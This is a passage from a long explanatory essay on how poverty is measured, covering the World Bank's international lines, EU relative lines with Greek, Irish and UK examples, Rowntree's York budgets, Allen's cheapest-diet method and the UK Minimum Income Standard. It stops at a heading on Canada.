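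Moatsos puts the increase at 200 million poor people, rather than 125 million. He doesn't show the calculation, but he cites a finding by Foster and colleagues that the changes to India's data and prices lowered the global count for 2021 by 77 million. Adding that to 125 million gives 202 million. If that is where his number comes from, it is roughly the increase in the world outside India. It leaves out a real part of the revision, so 125 million better measures the change in the global count. The larger figure describes the effect of the new line and prices before India's survey offset some of it.

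### India in 2011, three times

India shows how much a poverty rate can depend on which version of the line is used. The India Forum gives three of the Bank's poverty rates for India in 2011, and Moatsos points out that nothing in the lives of poor Indians explains the differences.

| PPP rates | Line | How the survey asked about consumption | Poverty rate, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1.90 | Past 30 days for everything | 22.8% |
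| 2017 | $2.15 | Mixed periods | 16.2% |
| 2021 | $3.00 | Mixed periods | 27.1% |

The third column concerns India's survey method. The older method asked people what they had consumed in the past 30 days. The newer one asks about the past week for perishable food, the past year for five kinds of rare purchase, and the past 30 days for everything else. People remember last week's food better than last month's, so the newer method records higher total consumption. The 2011–12 survey used both methods, so the Bank could switch that year to the newer one. The Bank also corrected for differences in living costs within India.

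The fall from 22.8 to 16.2 percent therefore combines the effects of a new survey method, new PPP rates and a new line. The rise from 16.2 to 27.1 percent comes from changes in the line and the prices, since the survey method stayed the same.

The three columns of numbers are easy to mix up, even in the Bank's own material. Its June 2025 fact sheet announces the $3.00 line but reports that extreme poverty in India fell from 16.2 percent in 2011–12 to 2.3 percent in 2022–23. The first figure matches the old $2.15 line, so the second almost certainly does too. Comparing 27.1 percent from the new series with that 2.3 percent would make India's progress look much greater than either series shows.

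### Objections to the method

The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge made the best-known case against the international line in *How Not to Count the Poor* (2010). They objected that nobody had derived the dollar amount from what a person needs, so it does not correspond to any fixed amount of food or shelter. PPP rates make this worse because they cover everything an economy consumes. Services such as haircuts and domestic help are cheap in poor countries and pull the general price level down, but the poor spend most of their money on food, which is not as cheap. Moatsos makes the point more mildly, noting that the programme that produces the PPP rates is meant to compare whole economies and average households.

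In a 2010 address to the American Economic Association, Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who later won the Nobel prize, identified a different fault in the Bank's line. India's national line was low for a country of its income. As India grew, it left the group of very poor countries whose lines the Bank averaged in 2008, and the average of the remaining group was higher. So economic growth in India helped to raise the global line and, with it, the number of Indians counted as poor. The same thing could have happened in 2025, when five countries left the group, but by luck some of their lines were above the median and others below it. The group will probably keep shrinking. According to the World Bank, low-income countries held almost 60 percent of the world's people in 1990 and hold less than 10 percent today.

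Moatsos tested the method on the European Union, where researchers at the European Commission have priced basic needs in each country using a common procedure. He took the median of their lines, $21.82 a day, and applied it to every member state, as the Bank does with low-income countries. Compared with the national lines, the median line reduced the number of people counted as poor by 82 percent in Finland and 53 percent in Belgium, and raised it by 56 percent in Romania. On average, a country's two poverty rates differed by almost 7 percentage points, when the average rate was only 15 percent.

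This is strong evidence against using one line to rank countries, provided that the separate European budgets describe the same standard of living. It is much weaker evidence against using one line to track whether poverty in a given country has risen or fallen. A line that is too high for Romania and too low for Finland will usually still show a fall in real incomes in both. The World Bank advises using a country's national line to assess poverty in that country.

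### Proposals for a much higher line

Even at $3.00, the line is about a tenth of the British one. Our World in Data applies a much higher line to the whole world, $30 a day, which is close to the lines of many rich countries, and finds about 80 percent of humanity below it. The Bank has moved some way toward higher lines. Since 2017 it has published lines typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, now $4.20 and $8.30, as well as a "societal" line that rises with a country's income. It also reports how far people fall short of $28 a day, which the World Bank's *Poverty* page calls a prosperity standard.

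The choice of line affects whether the number of poor people appears to have fallen over the past generation. The number below the extreme poverty line fell by about 1.5 billion between 1990 and 2022. Over the same period, the number below $8.30 rose from 3.7 billion to 3.8 billion, although the share fell because the world's population grew much faster. Someone who considers $8.30 a modest minimum can fairly say that the number of poor people has not fallen.

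The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (August 2026) argues that the low line tracks the people in greatest need, directs scarce money towards them, and follows the way the poorest countries define poverty. Regional figures support the first of these claims. According to Our World in Data, 43 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa live below $3 a day this year, compared with fewer than 2 percent in South Asia, where more than 80 percent live on between $3 and $10. A $30 line would count almost everyone in both regions as poor, and it would not register a South Asian family's rise from $2 to $8 a day. The higher line is useful for showing how much of the world is still poor by rich countries' standards, but it is poorly suited to tracking change among the poorest.

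### The advice to leave the line alone until 2030

In 2016 a commission appointed by the Bank and chaired by the British economist Anthony Atkinson made 21 recommendations on measuring global poverty. One was not to change the line before 2030, the deadline for the United Nations goal of ending extreme poverty, but the Bank has revised it twice since. The commission wanted the Bank to convert the $1.90 line into each country's currency once and then raise it with that country's own inflation, regardless of later PPP data. This would have given every country a fixed line much like the American one.

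The commission also asked the Bank to estimate the total error in the global count and to add a second indicator based on the cost of basic needs. The Bank rejected the second indicator because it would have been "paternalistic and disrespectful" to tell countries how to define poverty. Moatsos finds this reason hard to accept, since the Bank already replaces each country's own line with a common one.

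The World Bank argues that it should revise the line so that it keeps measuring poverty by the standards of the poorest countries, and that keeping old prices would mean knowingly using worse data. It recalculates the whole series at each revision, so the trend within a release stays consistent, and it still publishes estimates using the 2017 PPP rates. When statisticians revised the 2017 rates, though, the Bank left its poverty estimates as they were to avoid changing them too often.

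Moatsos blames the repeated jumps on the basic design of the line. A freeze would have prevented them, but it would not have solved the problem of surveys improving over time. At $2.38, the new data would have lowered the 2024 count by about 150 million, and much of that fall would have reflected a better questionnaire in India rather than higher living standards. A frozen line needs either unchanged surveys or an adjustment each time a survey improves, which is itself a revision. Freezing also keeps any errors in the 2011 price data and exposes each country's line to the same compounding index errors as the American one.

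In 2022 the Bank denied that it was "shifting the goalposts", which was reasonable because that year's revision moved the global rate by 0.2 points. Our World in Data says that the 2025 revision did shift them. The Bank wants fewer than 3 percent of people to be extremely poor in 2030, and now projects 9 percent. But it would probably have missed the goal without the revision. On a line raised only for inflation, 540 million people would be extremely poor, a little under 7 percent of the world's 2024 population and still more than twice the target.

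### The estimates of 2026

Even with the line unchanged, the count moves with every release, and the Bank publishes two a year. These are its successive estimates of the number of extremely poor people in 2024:

| Release | Line | Extremely poor in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $2.15 | 692 million |
| June 2025 | $3.00 | 817 million |
| September 2025 | $3.00 | 839 million |
| March 2026 | $3.00 | 847 million |
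| September 2026 | $3.00 | 824 million |

The World Bank (2026) attributed the increase in March mainly to Pakistan, where data from one new survey added 21 million poor people to the regional count. In September the World Bank (2026) lowered the global figure to 824 million.

For 2026, the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people below the line at 811 million, about one in ten, a share that has not changed since 2019. The United Nations' *No poverty* page gives 826 million for the same year and line, presumably from an earlier release. The fall from 2024 to the Bank's 2026 figure is 36 million if the March estimate for 2024 is used, and 13 million if the September estimate is used.

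Even that smaller fall rests partly on an assumption. Where a country has no recent survey, the Bank updates the last one using the growth rate of the national economy and assumes that everyone's consumption grew equally fast. If the poor did worse than average, the count won't show it until there is a new survey. The Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than now unless incomes per head grow faster.

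The next PPP rates, for 2024, are due in 2027, together with revised rates for 2021. The Bank took thirteen months to turn the last set of rates into a new line. At that pace, it could set another line in 2028, two years before the goal's deadline.

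## Lines set as a share of median income

Statisticians recalculate the European Union's poverty line from current incomes after every annual survey, while the World Bank's line changes only when the Bank revises it. The EU line is 60 percent of national median income, adjusted for household size, and people below it count as "at risk of poverty". *Income needed to avoid poverty* (Yanatma, 2025) reports that more than 72 million people, 16.2 percent of the EU's population, were below the line in 2024. Each member state has its own median, so this total adds up people below 27 different lines.

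### How statisticians compute the European line

Greece's poverty line is one example. The latest figures, in the Greek statistical authority's *Risk of Poverty or Social Exclusion* (ELSTAT, 2026), come from a 2025 survey that asked a sample of households about their income in 2024. Each household's total includes pay, property income, pensions, benefits and money from other households, after taxes and social contributions. Statisticians adjust this total for household size, take the median across all individuals, including children, and multiply it by 0.6 to get the poverty line.

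The Greek median was €11,700, so the line for a person living alone was €7,020. For a couple with two young children it was 2.1 times as much, €14,742. An estimated 1.99 million of the 10.16 million people in private households fell below their line, a poverty rate of 19.6 percent.

ELSTAT's *Risk of Poverty* (2020) explains that income excludes the rent that homeowners save by living in their own property, so a pensioner who owns her flat and a tenant with the same pension count as equally well off. The survey also leaves out people in institutions and reaches too few homeless people. Because it asks about income in the previous calendar year, a recession shows up in the poverty rate a year late.

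### Why the median, and why 60 percent

Researchers long used a share of mean income rather than the median. In *Monitoring Poverty Trends in Ireland*, a study from Dublin's Economic and Social Research Institute, Whelan, Layte and colleagues (2003) note that the mean is easy to understand and that the incomes of the rich may be relevant to whether others feel excluded. But a handful of very high incomes in a sample can shift the mean, and with it the poverty line, from one year to the next.

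The choice of line can determine whether measured poverty rises or falls. Between 1998 and 2001, the share of people in Ireland with incomes below half of the mean fell from 19.3 to 18.4 percent, while the share below 60 percent of the median rose from 19.8 to 21.9 percent.

In 2001 the EU's Social Protection Committee, a body of senior officials from the member states, recommended 60 percent of the median for the main indicator, with 40, 50 and 70 percent as secondary ones. The 60 percent figure was not derived from what people need. One practical consideration is that the median is lower than the mean, so half of the median makes a much lower line than half of the mean. In Ireland in 1994, 17.4 percent of people were below half of the mean and 15.6 percent were below 60 percent of the median, but only 6.0 percent were below half of the median. Switching from half of the mean to half of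 the median would have cut the number of people counted as poor there by almost two thirds, while switching to 60 percent of the median would have kept it roughly the same.

According to Whelan and colleagues, the committee was uneasy about calling everyone below 60 percent of median income poor, and labelled the indicators "low income". The European Commission and the Council later introduced the phrase "at risk of poverty".

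A convention is harmless if the other candidates tell the same story, but they don't always:

| | Below 50% of median | Below 60% | Below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1994 | 6.0% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Ireland, 2001 | 12.9% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Greece, 2019 | 12.3% | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Greece, 2025 | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.3% |

In Ireland all three rates rose, but the lowest more than doubled while the highest hardly changed. In Greece, from 2019 to 2025, poverty fell from 7.5 to 6.7 percent on the 40 percent line, fell slightly on the 50 percent line, rose on the 60 percent line and did not change on the 70 percent line. Anyone who reads only the official indicator, which uses the 60 percent line, will conclude that Greek poverty rose and won't be able to tell that this depends on a threshold a committee picked in 2001.

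### What moves the rate

Ravallion's observation that equal proportional growth leaves a relative rate unchanged takes two lines to prove. Let *y* be a person's income and *m* the median. The person is poor if

*y* < 0.6*m*

If every income is multiplied by the same positive number *k*, the ranking doesn't change, so the same person is in the middle and the new median is *km*. The condition becomes *ky* < 0.6*km*, and *k* cancels, so exactly the same people are poor whether incomes double or halve.

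The condition depends only on *y* and *m*, so changes in incomes above the median don't affect the rate as long as nobody crosses the median. For example, the rate would stay the same if the richest tenth doubled their incomes or lost half of them.

An equal cash payment to everyone lowers the poverty rate. If each person receives an amount *c*, someone with initial income *y* is below the line when *y* + *c* < 0.6(*m* + *c*), where *m* is the initial median. This simplifies to *y* < 0.6*m* − 0.4*c*. The payment is a larger share of a poor person's income than of the median income, so poor people's incomes rise relative to the median.

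In the remaining case, which is the most common in practice, incomes near the line and incomes near the median grow at different speeds. The more people there are close to the line, the more the poverty rate then changes. In the Greek figures for 2025, 11.7 percent of people were below €5,850 (half of the median) and 19.6 percent were below €7,020, so 7.9 percent were within this €1,170 band. If the median grows one percent faster than those people's incomes, the line rises by about €70 relative to them. If people are spread evenly across the band, this adds 70/1,170 × 7.9, or about half a percentage point, to the poverty rate. A gap of one percent a year for six years would add about three points, even if every poor household were better off by the end.

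### Two lines, the same people

An anchored line starts with the same poverty rate as the relative line it is based on. Any later gap between the two rates comes from the design of the lines, since both are applied to the same people and incomes. The EU adopted an anchored rate as a secondary indicator for this comparison.

| Country | Years | Relative rate | Anchored rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1996 to 1999 | 18% → 18% | 18% → 10% |
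| Ireland | 1994 to 2001 | 16% → 22% | 16% → 2% |
| Greece | 2008 to 2019 | 20.0% → 17.9% | 20.0% → 42.0% |
| United Kingdom | Year to March 2011 to year to March 2013 | 16% → 15% | 16% → 17% |

**Ireland.** The first Irish row contains Eurostat's official figures, which Whelan and colleagues report. Ireland's anchored rate fell faster over those three years than any other member state's. For the longer period, the relative rate comes from Whelan and colleagues' own survey, and the anchored rate comes from the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice's *Poverty and Inequality*, which froze the 60 percent line of 1994. The 2 percent figure is unofficial, but it fits with the survey's finding that the share below half of the 1994 mean, in real terms, fell from 17.4 to 2.4 percent.

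Unemployment had fallen sharply and real incomes had risen at every level. Benefits and pensions rose too, but more slowly than pay, so people who relied on them fell behind, which the anchored line did not show. The share of people living alone who were below the relative line rose from 7 percent in 1994 to 47 percent in 2001, and many of them were elderly women on state pensions. However, the relative line did not show that the poorest people in the country could buy far more than before.

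Ireland had a third measure, "consistent poverty", which counts people who both have a low income and go without basic items for lack of money. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that it fell from 15 to 5 percent between 1994 and 2001. This fall gives the anchored line less independent support than it seems to, because the researchers had kept the same eight items throughout, so their list was anchored as well. When Whelan and colleagues tried adding a telephone, central heating and a car, which many people in Ireland had come to see as necessities, the poor included a larger proportion of people over 65, the same group that the relative line had picked out.

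In Greece, average income per person, unadjusted for inflation, fell by 38 percent between the 2010 and 2016 surveys. The relative poverty rate rose to 23.1 percent in 2012, then declined to 17.9 percent by 2019, lower than before the crisis. Measured against the 2008 poverty line, the 2019 rate was 42.0 percent. About 2.5 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, had incomes between the two lines. They were poor by the 2008 standard but were not counted as poor in 2019 because the median had fallen.

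The relative line reflected some of the hardship in the first years, when the incomes of people who lost their jobs fell further than the median. The poverty gap was more informative. The typical person below the line had an income 25 percent short of it in 2008 and 33 percent short in 2013, even though the line had dropped. For people aged 65 and over, the relative rate was almost useless as a guide to living standards. In 2019, 12.2 percent of them were below that year's line, while 40.4 percent were below the 2008 line.

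Since then ELSTAT has published a second anchored rate, based on the 2019 line. In 2025 the same population had a poverty rate of 19.6 percent on the relative line, 28.1 percent on the 2008 line and 11.3 percent on the 2019 line. Since 2019, the relative rate has risen and both anchored rates have fallen a long way. The two anchored rates differ only in their base year. The 2019 line shows poverty falling by more than a third since 2019, but it doesn't show that more Greeks live below the 2008 standard today than in 2008. The 2008 line may be an unfair benchmark because that year was the top of an unsustainable boom, but then a line anchored at the bottom of a slump is unfair in the other direction, and it also hides the fall in incomes that came before it.

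**The United Kingdom.** British incomes fell much less than Greek incomes, so the effect on the two rates was small. The table uses Department for Work and Pensions figures for income before housing costs. Pay lagged behind prices after the recession, benefits held up better, and the median moved towards the line. The Economic Research Council's *Chart of the Week* (2014) listed the UK as one of only a few EU countries whose relative rate had improved significantly between 2008 and 2013. The anchored rate did not improve between 2011 and 2013, and may have worsened. Sampling error could produce a change of one percentage point either way, so the British episode shows at most that the two rates can move in opposite directions in a mild slump. The Greek episode is much better evidence of how far the rates can diverge.

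### Two British rates and a new base year

The British government publishes both rates every year, which makes it easier to notice when ministers quote only the one that suits them. The current source is *Households Below Average Income* (2026), which the Department for Work and Pensions released on 26 March. "Relative low income" means less than 60 percent of the current median. "Absolute low income" means less than 60 percent of the median in a reference year, adjusted for inflation, so it is an anchored line. Both are measured before and after housing costs.

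In the year to March 2025, median income before housing costs rose by 5 percent in real terms to £719 a week. Incomes rose across almost the whole distribution, and most in the middle. The relative poverty rate rose from 15 to 16 percent, while the absolute rate fell by one point to 16 percent. After housing costs, the relative rate rose from 19 to 20 percent and the absolute rate fell by one point to 20 percent. The pattern resembles the Irish boom on a smaller scale, but none of the changes in the poverty rates were statistically significant. The margin of error on the headline rates is close to two percentage points in each direction.

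The relative and absolute rates for 2025 are identical because the department has just changed the absolute measure's reference year from the year to March 2011 to the year to March 2025. The new line applies to figures from the year to March 2022 onwards, while earlier figures keep the 2011 line. *Households Below Average Income* announced a second stage for summer 2026, which would extend the change back to the year to March 2019. The department's guide, *How low income is measured in households below average income*, defines the absolute measure by the 2025 median, and its July projections of child poverty, *Low income poverty projections for children, FYE 2026 to FYE 2031* (2026), made the same switch.

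The department changed the line because it had changed how it measures incomes. Survey respondents tend to leave out some of the benefits they receive, and the department now takes these amounts from its own records. A 2011 line based on the old, incomplete answers would not be comparable with the new incomes. This is a sound reason for adjusting the line, but the new line also raises the standard, because real median income has grown since 2011 and 60 percent of the 2025 median buys more than 60 percent of the 2011 median did. Figures for 2022 to 2024 exist in both old and new versions, so the department could have used them to estimate how much the better records add to measured incomes and raised the 2011 line by only that amount.

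The median for the year to March 2024 was £688 a week in 2025 prices, so the relative line for a couple without children was about £413. A year later it was £431. A couple with £420 a week in 2025 prices in both years moved into relative poverty, although they could buy as much as before. On the absolute measure they were poor in both years, because the department, using its new base, now applies the £431 line to 2024 as well. For the same reason, absolute poverty in 2024 was higher than relative poverty, at about 17 percent against 15.

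The release explains the change and warns against comparing figures across the break. But the current series doesn't show how many people are poor by the 2011 standard. And if Britain goes into a slump in the next few years, the absolute line will measure the loss from a year of unusually strong income growth.

### Targets in law, and their removal

The Child Poverty Act 2010 set legally binding targets for these statistics. It required that, by the year to March 2021, fewer than 10 percent of children be in relative low income and fewer than 5 percent in absolute low income, the latter measured against a line frozen at its 2010–11 value. A third target, also 5 percent, covered children in families that had less than 70 percent of median income and lacked basic goods. A fourth, which the government later set at 7 percent, covered children who stayed below the relative line for years.

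A falling median makes the relative target easier to meet and the absolute target harder, so the Act partly guarded against a slump being counted as progress. But public attention went mainly to the relative rate. About 300,000 children moved above the relative line in the year to March 2011, and the government attributed this largely to the fall in median income in its 2012 consultation on child poverty. Ministers used this to argue against income targets in general, though the Act's absolute target already answered that objection.

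The Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 abolished all four targets and instead required reports on children in workless households and on children's attainment at school. Under section 4, the government must still publish the income measures every year.

The child poverty strategy of December 2025, *Our Children, Our Future*, has two headline measures. One is relative low income after housing costs, which stood at 27 percent of children in the year to March 2025. The other is a new measure, "deep material poverty", which counts children whose families lack at least four of 13 essentials. *Households Below Average Income* puts this at 13 percent, or 1.9 million children. Absolute low income is not a headline measure, so if median income fell, the strategy would depend on the deep material poverty measure to show that children were worse off. That measure would probably show this for the worst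 affected, but it would miss a family that went from lacking none of the items to lacking three.

### Does such a line measure poverty or inequality?

The oldest complaint about relative lines is that they measure inequality and call it poverty. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To be poor is to have too little.
2. If everybody's real income doubles, fewer people have too little.
3. A relative poverty rate doesn't change when everybody's income doubles.
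4. A number that responds only to how incomes compare with one another is a measure of inequality.
5. So a relative poverty rate measures inequality, not poverty.

The third premise is the algebra above, and no defender of relative lines disputes it.

The fourth is wrong as it stands. Take five people with incomes of 13, 16, 20, 40 and 90. The line is 12, so nobody is poor, yet the richest has almost seven times as much as the poorest. The example also shows that relative poverty can be abolished, contrary to the popular idea that it can't be because somebody must always be below average. A measure of inequality should respond when the rich pull away from everyone else, and the relative poverty rate doesn't. In Ireland this rate climbed through the late 1990s, but the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice reports that the Gini coefficient was 0.31 in both 1994–95 and 1999–2000. The Gini coefficient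 is a standard measure of inequality, on which 0 is complete equality and 1 means one person has everything. The Gini figures come from a different survey than the poverty rates, so the two aren't perfectly comparable.

A critic can make the narrower claim that the rate measures inequality within the lower half of the distribution. That claim is accurate, and it is enough for the argument, because inequality in the lower half is still different from having too little. The dispute is therefore about the first two premises.

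Defenders accept the first premise but ask what people have too little for. The Irish government's 1997 strategy counted people as poor if they could not afford a standard of living that Irish society generally regarded as acceptable. If that standard rises with incomes, doubling everybody's income would not necessarily reduce the number who fall short of it, so the second premise fails. The British sociologist Peter Townsend built a theory of relative deprivation on this idea.

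The American budgets and Gallup answers that Fisher collected are good evidence for the reply over several decades. But most of them rose by a smaller percentage than incomes did, so they support a line that rises with incomes, though somewhat more slowly than a fixed share of the median.

The reply that needs move with median income is much weaker over a few years, especially in a slump. The Greek relative poverty rate for 2019 is right only if the income a household needed to live acceptably fell in proportion to the median over about a decade. Some expectations do fall in hard times, but the rents and debts people took on when they earned more don't shrink because their neighbours are poorer too, and neither does the price of heating.

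Official statisticians have partly conceded the point in their choice of words. Eurostat says its rate does not measure poverty, and the British department prefers "low income", while admitting that people commonly refer to its figures as poverty statistics. But these labels get dropped in headlines and targets, and they don't help anyone interpret a fall in the rate.

Whelan and colleagues, who defend the relative conception of poverty, concede that statistics should at least distinguish between a period when poor people's incomes rise but lag behind the average and one when their incomes fall while the average is stable. A relative line can show the same increase in poverty in both cases, so a line with constant purchasing power is needed to distinguish them.

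## Budgets for basic needs

A family on the European poverty line has 60 percent of the median income, but that figure doesn't show whether the family can heat its home or eat properly. A needs budget starts with questions like these. Its designers choose which needs count, list the goods that meet them, price those goods, and add an allowance for anything not listed.

Statistical offices in many developing countries use the cost-of-basic-needs method, which itemises only the food. Suppose an office chooses a food basket that supplies 2,100 calories a day and costs 100 a month. To set the allowance for everything else, it can look at households whose total spending is 100. They could just afford the basket if they bought nothing else, but they spend perhaps 30 on other things and eat less. The office infers that they need those things, so it adds 30 and sets the line at 130. Alternatively,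 it can look at households that spend 100 on food. If they also spend 60 on other things, the line is 160. Both procedures are reasonable, but the second gives a line 23 percent higher, and neither specifies what the allowance should buy.

Even the calorie requirement varies between countries. *Absolute Poverty*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2017), cites a comparison of ten poor countries whose requirements ranged from 2,030 to 3,000 calories per adult.

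### Rowntree's lists for York

For his first survey of York, in 1899, Seebohm Rowntree estimated the earnings of nearly every working-class family in the city. He put a family in "primary" poverty if it earned too little for the necessities of "merely physical efficiency" (Rowntree 1901, *Poverty in York 1901*). A family living on his scale could never take a train or a bus, buy a halfpenny newspaper or a concert ticket, or give anything to its church, according to his account quoted in the Rowntree Society's *Poverty in York*. About 10 percent of York's people were below the primary poverty line. Another 18 percent were in "secondary" poverty, earning enough for the necessities but spending part of the money on other things.

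When Rowntree returned in 1936, he drew up a more generous "human needs" list, with allowances for newspapers, books, a radio, beer, tobacco, holidays and presents. He used a modified version in 1950. The table's poverty lines, in constant prices, come from the University of Sussex's *Poverty lines for a couple plus three children*. Its poverty rates for 1899 and 1936 come from a companion table, *Poverty among working-class households, 1899-1937*.

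| Survey | List | Weekly line, couple with three children (2000 prices) | Working-class poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Primary poverty | £53.10 | 15.5% |
| 1936 | Primary poverty | £50.87 | 6.8% |
| 1936 | Human needs | £71.77 | 31.1% |
| 1950 | Modified human needs | £91.06 | 4.6% |

The 1936 survey is the most instructive because Rowntree applied both lists to the same households. Poverty had more than halved since 1899 by the old list, but was twice the 1899 rate by the new one. The gap of 24 percentage points between the two 1936 rates comes entirely from the change of standard. Anyone who saw only the first and third rows would conclude that York had become much poorer.

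Between 1936 and 1950 the line rose by another 27 percent in real terms, yet the poverty rate fell to 4.6 percent. If the price index is sound across the war years, a lower line can't explain the fall. Rowntree gave most of the credit to the post-war welfare reforms. Some observers doubted that poverty had fallen so steeply, and Bailey and Hatton, in *Seebohm Rowntree and the Post-War Poverty Puzzle*, went back to the surviving records to make the 1950 line more consistent with the 1936 one.

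Rowntree's 1899 list also depended on judgement, though it seems to cover only physical needs. The economic historians Gazeley and Newell argue that he misjudged what children need and how much money larger families save by sharing. When they corrected his poverty line using evidence from a household spending survey of the time, primary poverty in York was 5 or 6 percent of the population instead of 10.

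### The cheapest adequate diet

Allen wanted an international line that rested on survival and health instead of on whatever national governments had chosen. For the food, he used linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of things that meets a set of minimum requirements. Write *F*ᵢ for the quantity of food *i*, *p*ᵢ for its price, *n*ⱼᵢ for the amount of nutrient *j* in one unit of it, and *R*ⱼ for the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is to

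minimise Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*F*ᵢ

subject to Σᵢ *n*ⱼᵢ*F*ᵢ ≥ *R*ⱼ for every nutrient *j*, and *F*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every food *i*

Suppose flour costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 1.50. Both supply 3,500 calories a kilo, but beans have 200 grams of protein and flour has 100. For someone who needs 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, the cheapest diet is 0.6 kilos of flour, which costs 0.60. If the protein requirement rises to 80 grams, the cheapest diet becomes 0.4 kilos of flour and 0.2 kilos of beans, which costs 0.70. Stricter requirements can never lower the minimum cost, and reaching that minimum never takes more foods than there are requirements.

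The standard economic model of a consumer replaces the nutrient requirements with a single condition, that the person reach a given level of satisfaction. It therefore accounts for taste, which Allen's version ignores. The economist George Stigler, who first posed the diet problem in 1945, found that the cheapest American diet for 1939 was a year's supply of wheat flour, dried beans, evaporated milk, cabbage and spinach, but he thought nobody should eat it.

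Allen solved the problem for 20 countries, from Niger to the United States, using 2011 prices. He tried four sets of requirements, each stricter than the last.

| Daily requirements | Foods in the diet (average) | Food per person per year (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 calories | 1 | 131 kg |
| 2,100 calories, 50 g protein, 34 g fat | 2.4 | 200 kg |
| The same, plus iron, folate, thiamine, niacin, vitamins C and B12 | 5.0 | 344 kg |
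| The same, plus six more vitamins and minerals | 6.4 | 426 kg |

When the diet only had to supply enough calories, the result in eight countries was about a cup of vegetable oil a day and nothing else, which would kill people. The second diet contained almost no vitamin C and would have caused widespread scurvy. The fourth required each person in China to eat 763 kilos of food a year. Allen chose the third, which he calls the basic diet. It consists mostly of grain, with some vegetables or cassava, a little oil, and a little fish or milk.

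He also argued that the basic diet resembles what poor people eat. In eleven developing countries, it weighed 293 kilos a year on average, against actual consumption of 334 kilos in 1961. In the United States, Britain and France, the figures were 314 and 906. The comparison is loose because the diets were computed from 2011 prices, while the consumption figures are national averages from fifty years earlier. The method also chose millet and sorghum for India and China, where most people ate rice and wheat. Still, the comparison suggests that, because of prices and hunger, the poor are much less able to choose food by taste than Stigler's Americans were.

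For everything else, Allen wrote an explicit and very austere list. Each person gets three square metres of housing, about the density of Nairobi's slums, and 25 grams of soap a week. Fuel, light and clothing depend on the climate. He scaled the clothing allowance between the figures in two surveys of poor workers, from Bombay in the 1920s and St Petersburg in 1907–08. The St Petersburg workers used nearly three times as much cloth or its equivalent. The budget includes no money for school or medical care.

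The World Bank's line was then $1.90 a day. Allen's budget with the second diet, which causes scurvy, averaged $1.84 in the developing countries. His budget with the basic diet cost about 40 percent more than the Bank's line. Across the 17 countries with usable data, it implied 50 percent more poor people than the Bank counted. The increase was 20 percent in India and 74 percent in China. In Indonesia, the poverty rate rose from 14 to 46 percent. In several African countries, the budget cost less than $1.90.

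Allen also found that 4.6 million Americans, 1.5 percent of the population, lived below a basic-needs budget for the United States of $3.72 a day. Three square metres of cheap housing in an American city cost $1.76 a day, so someone living on the Bank's line would have had 14 cents left for food and everything else.

The Bank has since raised its line to $3.00 in 2021 prices. Allen's average for developing countries would be about $3.20 if adjusted only for American inflation, so most of the gap between the two has closed. But a single dollar amount still can't reflect the differences between countries, because costs are low in parts of Africa and almost twice as high in parts of Asia.

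### Asking the public

Allen chose the items on his list himself. In Britain, researchers at Loughborough University leave most of the choice to members of the public. Their Minimum Income Standard, which began in 2008, is the income a household needs to take part in society as well as to eat and keep warm. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity founded by Seebohm Rowntree's father, funds the research.

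Each group has six to eight people from one type of household, such as pensioners or parents, and decides what that type of household needs. Members imagine walking through the home of an invented person, rather than describing their own needs, and agree on what has to be in it, how good each item should be and how long it should last. A nutritionist checks the menus, and an energy specialist calculates how much fuel is needed. Later groups settle disagreements, and the researchers then price the list in shops. Every four years, new groups draw up a new list from scratch. Halfway through each cycle, other groups review the list, and they may change an item only if they agree on a reason.

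The latest review is the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). A single adult of working age needs £483 a week, including £137 for rent, and has to earn £31,500 a year to cover this. A couple with two children needs to earn £77,400 between them, and a lone parent with two children needs to earn £67,600. Full-time work at the legal minimum wage brings the single adult to 73 percent of the standard, the couple to 80 percent and the lone parent to 67 percent.

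Most of the list has stayed the same since 2008. The main changes are these:

| Year | Added | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A second-hand car, and a computer with internet access, for families with children | |
| 2014 | Home internet for all households; private renting for working-age adults without children | Landline telephone and frequent meals out for working-age adults without children |
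| 2024 | £200 a year for private healthcare for parents and other working-age adults | |
| 2026 | Private renting for everyone else; the £200 for pensioners; a streaming subscription for working-age adults without children | Social housing; flooring, which private landlords supply |

The entries for 2012 and 2014 draw partly on the BBC's *Do you live above the bread, butter and jam line?* and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A minimum income standard for the UK in 2014* (2014).

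Adding a new item doesn't always make the budget more expensive. Davis, Hirsch and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Income Standard for the UK, 2008–2018*, found that smartphones and laptops had become necessities over the decade, while the total cost of keeping in touch had gone down. Most budgets rose by about a third in that time and consumer prices by a quarter, which implies a modest rise in the standard. The standard for most households didn't rise at all when measured against the older retail price index, which rose by 37 percent and which Davis and colleagues think may be closer to what poor households pay.

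The standard also stayed steady when incomes fell. Real median income dropped after the financial crisis, and a relative line would have dropped with it. But the BBC reported in 2012 that the minimum set by the groups was almost exactly the same in real terms as four years earlier. As a share of median income, the budgets rose until 2013. The standard worked much better in a slump than the Greek relative line did, although Britain's slump was far milder.

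The change from social to private housing in 2026 is harder to classify. The groups still thought social housing was good enough, but they dropped it because they no longer believed a household could get it within a reasonable time. The need stayed the same, but the cheapest realistic way to meet it became much more expensive. A single pensioner's budget is now about £5,000 a year higher than it would be in social housing. Yet more pensioners rent from councils and housing associations than from private landlords, and those who already have a social tenancy don't face the extra cost.

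The change also affects comparisons over time. Out-of-work benefits gave a lone parent with two children 43 percent of the standard in 2025 and 36 percent in 2026. If the budget still included social housing, the 2026 figure would have been 44 percent. Families on benefits lost almost nothing between the two years, but a family that has to find a home now is in a much worse position than the 2025 budget implied.

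### Redrawing Canada's basket

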